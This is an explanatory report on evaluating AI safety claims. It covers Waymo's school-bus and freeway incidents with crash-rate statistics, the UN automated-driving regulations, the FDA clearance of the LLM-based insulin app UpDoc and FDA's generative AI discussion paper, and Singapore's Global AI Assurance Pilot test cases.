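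On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV during school drop-off. Waymo reported minor injuries. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough given the time, the school and the children nearby, and what the car did after the impact. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) also opened an investigation.

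A careful human driver might also have hit a child who ran out from behind an SUV, so the collision alone does not show that the car drove badly. To judge the car's driving, investigators need to decide how fast a careful driver would have been going. A safety case should specify that speed before deployment, as part of its definition of acceptable behaviour near a school.

### Closed freeway lanes

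Waymo's next major problem came on 18 May 2026, when its cars drove into active freeway construction zones in California. In June it recalled thousands of cars, some of which had driven past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

The corrective measures did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Also that month, a car tried to overtake police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports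 that the ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide and filed a recall covering 4,488 cars. It said the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. As of late November, it was still working on a permanent fix. In safety-case terms, it had removed freeways from the operational design domain because it could no longer support its safety claim there.

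A second recall, filed on the same day, concerned police directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) says the recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had finished installing the fix for this problem on 6 November.

In both the school-bus and freeway cases, Waymo noticed a fault, changed the software and filed a recall, as a well-run safety programme should, but violations continued. An auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for fixing faults, but to find out whether a fix works, someone has to test the cars around school buses and closed lanes and count the failures. California could enforce its judgement immediately because Waymo needs the state's permission to operate.

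### The mileage argument

Waymo's main reply to criticism is that its cars crash much less often than human drivers. The difficulty with testing this claim for deaths is that they are rare. In 2016, the US research institute RAND published a well-known calculation based on a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet's rate is no higher, the fleet would have to drive

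3.0 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. RAND concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving before they deployed their cars.

Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week, enough to cover 275 million in about 16 months. It reports over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. But the 275-million-mile requirement applies only if there were no deaths, whoever caused them, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million. Waymo's headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries, so they do not show whether its record meets this condition.

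The death rate for human drivers also varies. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022, which would reduce the required distance to about 224 million miles. Both national rates include country roads and other places where Waymo does not drive, so neither is quite the right standard for a city taxi.

Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. An estimate accurate to within 20% needs about 96 deaths, because (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 96. At the human rate, that many deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles, or about 42 years of driving at Waymo's present pace. A safer fleet would need even more miles. Researchers therefore mostly compare more common outcomes, such as injuries and airbag deployments.

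### How Waymo's crashes compare with human drivers'

Waymo's *From the road* (2026) compares more than 220 million miles that Waymo cars drove through March 2026 with human driving in the same areas of five cities. It counts every crash involving a Waymo car, regardless of fault. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published percentages and differences.

| Crashes causing | Reduction | Fewer crashes | Expected of human drivers | Involving Waymo |
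|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious or fatal injury | 94% | 47 | about 50 | about 3 |
| Airbag deployment | 82% | 305 | about 370 | about 67 |
| Any reported injury | 82% | 707 | about 860 | about 155 |

The figure for serious injuries is based on about three crashes. If the human benchmark is treated as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 82% to 99%, and even 82% would be a large improvement. The Atlanta figures are much weaker evidence on serious injuries. Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crashes there, but human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.2 over the same distance, with about a 30% chance of having none.

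In data to the end of June, the reduction was 95% for serious injuries and 82% for all injuries. Waymo also reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists.

An earlier study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, compared rates for 11 types of crash over 56.7 million miles. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo's rate of airbag crashes was 91% lower than the human benchmark, with a confidence interval of 76% to 98%. The study found no type in which Waymo was significantly worse, but this is weak evidence for rare types, because a small sample could miss even a substantial increase.

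Outside researchers also find a reduction, though a smaller one for less serious crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) cites a 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, that found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher whom Waymo quotes, says consistent results across cities strengthen the conclusions.

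The strength of Waymo's safety case depends heavily on which human drivers it is compared with. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall. Compared with people driving recent cars with modern safety aids, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer cars explain little of the difference. An average human benchmark still includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it does not show that a car drives as well as a careful, sober person.

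Jang identifies another problem in the federal crash reports. About 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car, where there was no occupant to injure. Injuries occurred in 28% of the driverless crashes Jang compared and 66% of the human-driven ones. Counting only occupied driverless cars raises the driverless figure to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. This problem affects comparisons of all injuries more than comparisons of pedestrian injuries.

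Jang also finds that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were usually struck from behind. Their ratio of striking to being struck was 0.12, compared with 1.0 for human drivers. Driverless cars may cause some of these crashes by braking abruptly. Jang finds no sign of this in the data, but the companies write the accounts of the crashes, and these often leave out facts recorded elsewhere in the same reports.

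Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Waymo has based its human benchmarks on surface streets, so the comparison offers little reassurance about freeways. Crash statistics also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a collision, as in all 11 closed-lane incidents, so a fleet can have a very good crash record and still regularly do something dangerous.

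### Why an update weakens the evidence

Waymo's cars drove the 270 million miles on many versions of its software, and the fleet now includes two generations of driving system. If an update makes the cars worse at recognising closed lanes, the safe miles driven before it provide no evidence of the new fault.

Suppose the whole fleet has used a new version for four weeks, or about 16 million miles, without a death. By the 3/n rule, its death rate could still be as high as 19 per 100 million miles, 17 times the rate in RAND's calculation. Changes in more common outcomes, such as injury crashes, are detectable much sooner. At Waymo's past rate, the fleet would have about 11 injury crashes in 16 million miles, so a doubling to 22 would probably be noticeable within a month. But a fault that appears only near school buses might not noticeably change the total.

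Miles driven by the old version are still some evidence of the new version's safety if the two behave much alike. Developers can look for differences by running both versions on recordings of past drives. However, a recording cannot show how other drivers would have reacted if the car had braked earlier. For that, developers need a simulation in which the other vehicles respond, and evidence that their responses are realistic.

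The record is also fairly recent. Waymo had reported about 171 million miles by the end of 2025, so it drove roughly a third of the total in the first half of 2026. The continued low crash rate suggests that updates have not made the system much less safe overall. A safety case for the next version can include this as evidence that Waymo's development process works, but it also needs tests of what has changed.

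### The United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) describes the two parallel texts: UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, a model that other countries can turn into national law.

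Both require an automated system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", a stricter benchmark than the average driver used in most crash comparisons. The manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, meaning the organisation and procedures for controlling risk throughout a vehicle's life. It must also submit a safety case showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk, with evidence from simulation, closed tracks and real roads. The rules are written for software that does not learn while the car is driving.

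The rules contain few fixed pass marks. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. One practical reason is that automated systems differ too much for one set of tests, since a motorway system and a city taxi meet different hazards. A manufacturer could also tune either system to pass a short, published list of manoeuvres.

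Assessors can still run their own tests. Draft guidance collected by GlobalAutoRegs suggests choosing tests that suit the system's operational design domain and the claims in its safety case. For example, an assessor could test the school-bus claim on a track or in simulation, using a bus partly hidden by a lorry. If the system is involved in a collision during testing, the manufacturer must investigate the cause and, if the system contributed, show that it has dealt with the problem before approval. The guidance does not require test laboratories to be accredited.

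This flexibility leaves much to the assessor's judgement. Laboratories drop-testing the same helmet model should get similar readings, but assessors may disagree about whether a safety case covers enough situations. The draft guidance acknowledges that no single measure can reliably show that it does.

Such disagreements matter most in countries that approve vehicles before sale, including EU members, Japan and South Korea. A manufacturer there must convince one national authority, and the other countries applying the regulation then accept that approval. A lenient authority could therefore let vehicles with a weak safety case into many markets. Sandhu and colleagues expect the EU to make compliance a condition of sale for systems that can take over the whole driving task. CTV News reports that a UN official told AFP the regulation should take effect in January 2027.

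In the United States and Canada, manufacturers certify their own compliance, and the global text has no legal force in either country until its government adopts some or all of it. The US representative said her country intended to publish the draft for public comment, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). If the United States adopted the text, companies such as Waymo would still certify their own compliance, but against a standard that requires a safety case. China is also outside the approval agreement and is writing its own, more detailed rules based on the global text.

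According to Sandhu and colleagues, makers of driverless cars must report critical events to regulators quickly after deployment, in some cases send a fuller report within 30 days, and submit safety data once a year. Reportable events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the operational design domain. A car that smoothly passes a stopped school bus does not clearly fit any of these categories. In Austin, the evidence of cars passing stopped buses came from the school district, so regulators may still need reports from people outside the company.

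Remote assistance played a part in both the January school-bus violation and the San Francisco stoppages, but the drafting group lists it among the subjects that the first version does not address. The group also plans future work on how to handle system updates. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

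## UpDoc, a language model inside a cleared medical device

UpDoc is a phone app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. Patients report their blood sugar to a conversational agent by voice or text, and the app gives them an insulin dose. FDA, the US medical device regulator, cleared it for sale on 23 December 2025 under file number K253281. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, its maker, also called UpDoc, announced the clearance in June 2026 and described the product as the first software device of its kind to use patient-facing large language models.

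US car makers certify their own cars, but a company needs FDA clearance before it can sell software that sets insulin doses. FDA based its decision on documents and test results that UpDoc supplied, so the evidence is first-party but was reviewed by a regulator.

### Equivalence to an older dose calculator

UpDoc used the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise new questions of safety or effectiveness. UpDoc's predicate was Hygieia's d-Nav, which calculates a patient's next insulin dose from glucose readings. FDA classifies both devices under a regulation for lung-function calculators that also covers drug-dose calculators. The review took 85 days.

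A device with no suitable predicate usually goes through De Novo review, FDA's route for new types of device. In *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, suggests that UpDoc avoided De Novo review because its language model surrounds a narrow function that follows fixed rules.

In its summary, published with the clearance letter from FDA (2025), the company names voice and chat as a key difference from d-Nav, whose patients type in their data. The comparison table in FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists only one difference, the insulin products each device supports.

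UpDoc can also raise a dose faster than D-Nav. D-Nav raises it at most once a week, whereas UpDoc lets the healthcare provider choose an interval of three to ten days, depending on the insulin. Both normally limit each change to 20%. At a three-day interval, seven increases of 20% in three weeks would multiply a dose by 3.6, compared with 1.7 for three weekly increases. A careful provider would choose smaller steps, and the provider also sets a maximum dose in UpDoc.

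### One spoken reading

UpDoc's cloud software has a Conversation Service, which talks to the patient, and a Clinical Service. The provider chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the rule for adjusting the dose. The software computes each dose from these settings. The public documents do not describe the boundary between the two services in detail. Innolitics infers from these documents and the company's patents that the language model turns speech into structured data and fixed rules do the rest.

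Suppose a patient takes 20 units of insulin a day, and the provider's rule is to raise the dose by 10% if the last three morning readings average more than 130 mg/dL. The previous two readings were 122 and 126. This morning the meter shows 118, and the patient says "one eighteen". Speech recognition transcribes this, and the language model extracts a glucose value of 118, taken today before breakfast. The Clinical Service calculates an average of 122 and leaves the dose at 20 units. The agent then tells the patient that the dose is unchanged.

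If the software transcribes "one eighty" instead, the average becomes 143 and the dose rises to 22 units. The calculation is correct but uses a wrong reading. The 20% limit doesn't catch the error because the increase is only 10%, and a check for impossible values would accept 180. The patient might notice if the app read the number back. A glucose meter connected by Bluetooth would avoid the problem by sending the reading directly.

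A single increase of 10% would probably do little harm. Other errors at the boundary could be worse.

| Error | Possible effect | Check that might catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The software stores an after-breakfast reading as a before-breakfast one | The dose rises unnecessarily | Comparing the time of the reading with the time of the meal |
| The patient skipped yesterday's insulin, but the software records it as taken | The dose looks too small, so it rises | The patient or provider reads the dosing history |
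| The patient mentions feeling shaky, and the model leaves it out | A safety lock fails to engage | A fixed yes-or-no question about symptoms before each increase |
| The agent misstates the calculated dose | The patient takes the wrong amount | The app displays the number directly from the Clinical Service |

FDA's documents confirm that the app keeps a dosing history and displays current instructions, but not that it has the other checks. The missing symptom is probably the most dangerous error in the table, because shakiness can be a sign of low blood sugar, which more insulin would make worse. If a patient reports a symptom that the provider's plan does not cover, UpDoc locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention, but only if the Conversation Service passes the symptom on.

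### What the fixed core leaves to prove

Separating the two services makes it possible to test the dosing rules like ordinary software. The same inputs always produce the same dose, and a glucose reading is a whole number in a limited range, so a tester can run every possible value through a rule and check that the dose changes at the right point.

The main remaining question is whether the Conversation Service correctly records what patients say and correctly reports the dose. Testing this is easier than testing a language model that chooses doses itself. Clinicians might disagree about the best dose, but a tester who plays a recording of "one eighteen" knows that the right answer is 118.

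The test still has to be large. Suppose the service gets one reading in 200 wrong and patients catch 90% of these errors. The calculation then uses a wrong value for one reading in 2,000, which is 50 a day if 100,000 patients each report one daily reading. Showing that fewer than one reading in 1,000 is wrong takes about 3,000 trials without an error, and the result may not hold for a different accent or a noisy kitchen. Testing for missed symptoms is harder, because patients can mention them in many ways, often while talking about something else.

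### The testing that UpDoc submitted

UpDoc submitted software tests under the medical software standard IEC 62304, cybersecurity tests, and human factors tests, which check whether people can use a device safely. In the human factors tests, clinicians carried out critical tasks, as did patients with varying experience of technology and diabetes care. FDA concluded that both groups could do so without errors that would compromise safety or treatment. Its summary does not give the number of participants or the share of spoken readings that the software recorded correctly.

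The company's summary has one sentence on clinical testing: "No clinical testing was performed." The submission therefore contained no trial showing that UpDoc's patients had better blood sugar or fewer dangerous lows. This is common in the 510(k) route, where the predicate supports much of the case. But d-Nav's record supports only the dose calculation and provides no evidence about spoken input, because patients don't talk to d-Nav.

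### The Stanford trial

UpDoc grew out of research at Stanford University, where a voice assistant for insulin did well in a small randomised trial. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) describes the trial, which followed 32 adults with type 2 diabetes for eight weeks. All were starting or adjusting basal insulin, the long-acting kind usually taken once a day. Each was assigned either to standard care or to the assistant, which ran on a smart speaker.

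| Outcome | Voice assistant (16 patients) | Standard care (16 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to the best dose | 15 days | more than 56 days |
| Insulin doses taken as instructed | 82.9% | 50.2% |
| Patients reaching the glucose goal | 13 | 4 |
| Average change in fasting glucose | −45.9 mg/dL | +23.0 mg/dL |

These differences are large and unlikely to be due to chance. They are good evidence that frequent adjustment under a doctor's rules can work at home. The trial had no group that typed the same data into an app, so it does not show whether conversation was responsible.

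The trial also provides little evidence about the safety of the cleared product. Even if none of the 16 patients using the assistant had come to harm, the true rate of harm could have been as high as 17%. UpDoc's clearance covers mealtime and mixed insulins as well as basal insulin. The trial finished in December 2022, before the release of GPT-4, one of the models that UpDoc reportedly used later. The trial's results therefore don't show how accurately a newer language model extracts readings and symptoms.

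### What the public record leaves out

Neither FDA document mentions a language model. Innolitics points out that they also omit the model's name and version, its instructions, and the settings that control how much its answers vary. Healthcare IT News reported in 2024 that UpDoc used several models, including GPT-4 and models from Google. No public information shows whether the cleared version uses any of them.

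In June 2026, Innolitics was unsure whether UpDoc's announcement referred to K253281 or to a newer clearance. In August, Innolitics cited K253281 as proof that FDA would clear a narrow language-model function, but MedTech Dive has since reported that no device on the market uses generative AI "in a regulated way". FDA's reviewers may have seen confidential details that would resolve this disagreement, but hospitals and patients relying on the public file cannot tell what FDA examined.

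### Changes that UpDoc can make

FDA also authorised a predetermined change control plan, so UpDoc can make the changes listed in it without a new submission. FDA's decision summary refers to six categories of change but lists only five: default values and clinical definitions, insulin products, dosing features, the user interface, and ways of entering data. Every change must keep the dosing logic deterministic and pass all planned software tests. Data imported from a new source must exactly match what the patient would have entered by hand.

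Some of these changes could have a larger effect than their category suggests. The plan classifies adding Spanish or Mandarin as an improvement to the user interface, but a language model may miss symptoms more often in one language than another. The plan also allows UpDoc to change how many glucose readings go into an average. If a patient's last three readings are 126, 122 and 142, their average is 130, and the rule in the earlier example leaves the dose unchanged. If UpDoc averaged only the last two, the result would be 132, and the same rule would raise the dose.

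Requiring every test to pass is a strict standard for the dosing software, but it is less informative for a language model, which may pass a test once and fail it the next time on the same recording. The public summary does not specify how often UpDoc must repeat each test.

Replacing the language model is not on the list. The company first decides for itself whether an unlisted change needs a new submission. If a supplier retired the model, UpDoc would have to make that judgement about a component it did not build.

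### FDA's two-axis grid

On 18 August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on devices like this one, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. FDA stresses on its page about the paper that it is not guidance and proposes no change in policy. The paper contains 26 questions, and FDA accepted comments until 19 October. The law firm Covington wrote in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could be months or years away.

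The paper places each function of a device on a grid. One axis is what the function does, ranging from giving general information, to directing someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other is the harm that could result from relying on a wrong output. For example, software that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection without supervision would carry less risk than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. An output that directs someone to act is still classed as directive if it adds "talk to your doctor."

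Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that FDA uses advice on adjusting basal insulin as an example of high risk. UpDoc gives this kind of advice, though its doses come from a provider's rules. If FDA adopted the grid, a similar product might need more clinical evidence than UpDoc submitted. This is uncertain because, as Covington notes, FDA has not said what evidence each part of the grid would require or which functions count as medical devices.

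The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents device makers and model developers among other businesses, supports using two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples. It fears that a small difference in placement could lead to a large difference in regulation, and that companies would design products around the boundaries. It also objects to treating a function as riskier just because a patient uses it. FDA does so because patients often cannot check an output. With UpDoc, whether they can depends on the output. Patients can easily check a glucose reading that the app reads back, but not whether 22 units is the right dose.

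### Examining a device like a doctor

A tester cannot try everything a patient might say to a language model. FDA points out that nobody tests doctors on every case they might meet either. Doctors instead take exams, practise under supervision and face further checks during their careers, and the discussion paper proposes a similar sequence for devices.

The first stage is benchmarking, in which the maker runs many standard test cases through the finished device, not just the foundation model inside it. FDA lists ten abilities that a benchmark might cover. Three concern safety: recognising emergencies, staying within the device's purpose and expressing uncertainty. Four concern clinical skill, including arithmetic and asking for missing information. Two concern consistency, one across repeated runs and rewordings and the other across groups of patients, such as those with different accents.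 The tenth applies only to agents that plan and carry out several steps. Excessive caution also counts as failure, so a device can't pass by sending every patient to hospital.

The second stage is clinical confirmation, for which FDA suggests five approaches:

- running the device on records of real patients;
- running it alongside normal care with its output hidden;
- having trained actors play patients;
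- asking clinicians to judge its answers in real cases;
- following patients in a prospective study.

FDA would not require a prospective study for every device. The second approach would suit UpDoc well. Patients could speak their readings while a connected meter supplied the numbers for the dose calculation. The company could then count disagreements between the spoken and metered readings without putting anyone at risk.

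Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for verification and validation, which device makers already do. Lenz's more serious criticism is that FDA does not explain how makers should set pass marks for a device whose outputs vary. The Chamber would drop general "competency" and test each task in a device's intended use.

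Some of these disputes predate the paper. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that the industry group AdvaMed considered FDA's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its review routes. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. FDA received more than 500 comments on the 2026 paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

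### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after

FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. A maker could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after each change, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for shifts in the device's inputs or performance. FDA asks whether other AI systems could do some of this monitoring, and how to evaluate them.

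Innolitics strongly supports the exchange and has promoted it since 2024. It argues that a premarket study covers only one version of a device and can bankrupt a small company, whereas monitoring finds failures that nobody predicted. Its clients are device makers, who would benefit from lower costs before launch, but its point about versions is sound. Lenz notes that FDA has offered a similar exchange for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

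The drawback is that patients are exposed to a fault until someone finds it. Suppose a device makes a dangerous error in one conversation in 10,000 and handles 100,000 conversations a month. If clinicians review a random 1,000 each month, they will take ten months on average to see the first error, and by then the device will have made about 100. Ruling out that error rate before sale would take about 30,000 trials without that error. Monitoring is therefore a better substitute for evidence about errors that are common or that software can detect than for evidence about rare and serious ones. The exchange also requires makers to do the monitoring, and few makers of authorised AI devices have publicly committed to it.

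### When the model belongs to a supplier

Device makers often know little about the foundation models they use. FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily submit confidential information in a "master file", which device makers could cite in their own submissions. The file might include the model's design, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, and a promise to give notice of updates. Submitting a file would not mean that FDA had approved the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove that its own product was safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). A model developer with many other customers may see little reason to disclose so much.

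FDA also asks how makers should detect and respond to a supplier's update. A contract can require the supplier to announce updates, and Innolitics proposes running the same tests every night to catch unannounced changes. If a nightly set of 1,000 recorded readings normally produced about five errors and one night produced 20, the maker would have good reason to suspect a change. An increase from five to six would be within normal variation, so a small decline in accuracy would take many nights to detect.

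Healthcare providers want technology companies to bear responsibility. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups consider the makers best equipped to evaluate their tools. Holding the company responsible is reasonable for a misheard reading, which a clinic has no practical way to prevent, but less clearly so for UpDoc's dosing rules, which the provider sets.

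### Exam scores and real users

The comparison with doctors is weakest if it leads people to trust exam scores. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what they should do. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home.

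The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3% when given the descriptions directly. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Users often left out important details and did not always pick the right suggestion from the models' answers. Neither standard medical benchmarks nor tests with simulated patients predicted these failures. The participants were acting out written cases, and people who are really ill may describe their symptoms better or worse.

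Altering the questions can also lower the scores. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 68 multiple-choice exam questions with "none of the other answers", which then became correct. The accuracy of six models fell by 9 to 38 percentage points, with the smallest drops in the two built to reason step by step. This suggests that some of the models relied on recognising familiar answers. However, the study did not test people, who may also find the new format harder.

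The models in both studies are several generations old, and current ones would probably do better on the altered questions. They may also ask better follow-up questions, but a higher exam score would not show that they do. FDA's proposal partly addresses this by testing the finished device and adding clinical confirmation. Bean and colleagues' results suggest that the confirmation should involve ordinary users, because a trained actor may remember to mention a symptom that a patient would leave out. UpDoc's test would need to include patients who report a glucose reading and mention only in passing that they felt shaky in the night.

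## Singapore's pilot for testing applications built on language models

Singapore began testing finished applications the year before FDA proposed doing so for medical devices. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and its non-profit subsidiary, AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. The pilot paired 17 organisations that ran or planned to run applications built on language models with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of these 33 participants came from Singapore and the rest from eight other places, including Britain, Germany and the United States. The applications included an airport's chatbot for travellers, a coding assistant and a WhatsApp service that checks suspected scams.

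The organisation testing an application could not be the one that built or ran it. Testers also had to measure how the application behaved, rather than check whether its owner had followed a procedure. The pilot therefore produced third-party tests of products, whereas the Waymo audits examined the company's management and processes. No law required the pilot's tests, and they had no common pass mark.

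### Why the pilot tested whole applications

Developers of foundation models mostly test them for general knowledge and harmful answers. AI Verify Foundation gives two reasons why a company building on such a model needs further testing. The first is context, since a hospital can tolerate far fewer invented facts than an office helpdesk. The second is complexity, because an application connects the model to databases, documents and other software, and each connection can fail.

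Thirteen of the 17 applications used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the passages it finds along with the user's question. If the search finds the right passage 95% of the time, and the model answers correctly from it 97% of the time, the application would give a correct, properly supported answer about 92% of the time, but a test of the model alone would show 97%.

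The instructions given to a model also affect its accuracy. Resaro, one of the testing firms, found that the same model could pass tests for invented content in one system and fail them in another, depending on the structure of the prompt and the subject. Resaro's *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant* gives no figures for this.

### Summarising colonoscopy reports

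Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital in Singapore, had built an application that reads a patient's colonoscopy report and the laboratory's report on any tissue removed. The application extracts eight facts, such as the number and size of polyps (growths in the bowel), and uses American guidelines to recommend when the patient should have the next colonoscopy. The hospital wanted to use it widely without staff checking every summary.

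AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes the test. The hospital worried about wrong facts and advice that departed from the guidelines. It also doubted whether its existing automatic score, from a popular open-source tool, matched experts' judgments. It supplied about 100 anonymised past reports, for which specialists had recorded the correct facts and recommendations. SoftServe, a software consultancy, wrote ordinary programs to make four comparisons.

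| Comparison | Example of an error it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Extracted facts with the specialists' facts | A polyp's size is wrong |
| Recommendation with the specialists' recommendation | The next colonoscopy is too late |
| Extracted facts with one another | The application reports no adenomas (polyps that can become cancerous) but gives a size for the largest one |
| Recommendation with the guidelines' rules, applied to the extracted facts | The facts are right, but the advice does not follow from them |

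Only the first two comparisons need specialists' answers, so the hospital could run the other two on every new report.

The programs sometimes found a correct recommendation based on a wrong fact. This can happen because the 2020 version of the guidelines recommends another colonoscopy in three years both for a patient with five to ten small adenomas and for a patient with any adenoma of 10 mm or more. If a patient has six adenomas and the application reads the largest as 8 mm instead of 12 mm, the recommendation is still three years. For a patient with only two adenomas, the same mistake could delay the next colonoscopy from three years to between seven and ten. A test that checked only recommendations would miss the mistake in the first case and might never include a case like the second.

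The hospital and SoftServe kept the scores confidential. The published case suggests that extracting facts one at a time was significantly more accurate than extracting all eight together. But this is weak evidence, because the case describes the facts extracted one at a time as the reference answers, which would make them right by definition.

The hospital changed its prompt so that the application listed the eight facts in a fixed format, which made the tests possible. SoftServe also suggested showing the passage behind each fact and sending uncertain cases to a person, but the case does not record whether the hospital did either. The work took about 30 hours. Both organisations recognised that 100 reports could not cover the variety of real ones. If the application had got 95 of the 100 right, its true accuracy could have been between about 89% and 98%.

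### An assistant for money-laundering investigators

Tookitaki sells software that alerts banks to possible money laundering. Its FinMate assistant summarizes each alert and answers investigators' questions through a chatbot. Resaro tested FinMate on Tookitaki's own test system rather than at a bank, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Tookitaki X Resaro* (2025). The main risks were false statements about a customer and misuse by bank staff, such as looking up other customers' personal details.

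Resaro had no access to bank data, so it created records with known facts. It tested 400 summaries: 200 in English, 100 in Mandarin and 100 from records that it had deliberately damaged. The damage included misspelt names, missing values, negative ages and fields that contradicted each other. Resaro also wrote 300 questions for the chatbot, including some attempts at misuse.

The metrics were precision (the share of stated facts that are correct) and recall (the share of required facts that are stated correctly). If an alert contains ten required facts and the summary states nine of them, eight correctly, precision is 89% and recall is 80%. A language model extracted the facts from each response, and programs compared them with the known facts. The programs checked values as well as the similarity of the text, because two sentences can differ only in that one says $9,000 and the other $90,000.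 If the extracting model overlooked a correct fact, FinMate's score would be lower even though its response included that fact.

Resaro spent about 120 hours on the work and Tookitaki about 30. Computing cost only about 290 Singapore dollars, partly because access to a model from the technology company HPE was free.

Neither company published a score. Resaro says the work helped to "confirm governance controls were airtight", but the test could not show that. Even if all 300 questions had been attempts at misuse and FinMate had refused every one, up to 1% of similar attempts could still succeed. Tookitaki's chief executive says the testing made the product more resilient but does not name any specific change. The published lessons include keeping better logs and telling the model explicitly how to handle damaged data.

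### General findings and unpublished results

Deciding what to test took much of the participants' time. AI Verify Foundation reports that many pairs spent 50 to 100 hours in total over two to four weeks, and that most testers used only a few hundred test cases. Testers of 13 applications had trouble finding suitable data. Participants also underestimated how much help they would need from doctors, compliance staff and other experts, who had to choose which risks to test, supply correct answers and check the automatic scores.

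The pilot provides little evidence about how well the applications worked. IMDA and the foundation chose not to see the test results, and some participants did not allow the report to name them. Organisations volunteered and chose which risks to test, so one that expected an embarrassing result could choose not to take part or test something else. The testing firms, which benefit if more companies buy tests, helped draw the lessons.

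The pilot also does not show whether two testers would reach the same conclusion about the same application. Two applications had more than one testing firm, but at Changi Airport, for example, one firm simulated ordinary travellers and the other attacked the chatbot. Some companies probably took part because of the confidentiality, and their accounts of how they tested are still useful.

### Building a test when real data is scarce

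Past records are a good starting point, but someone usually has to remove personal details and add the right answers. A new application may have no records at all. To test a road-safety chatbot, Verify AI had a language model write questions from the document the chatbot used. This is quick, and the document supplies the answers, but the questions are mainly ones the document can answer, while real users also ask about things it does not cover.

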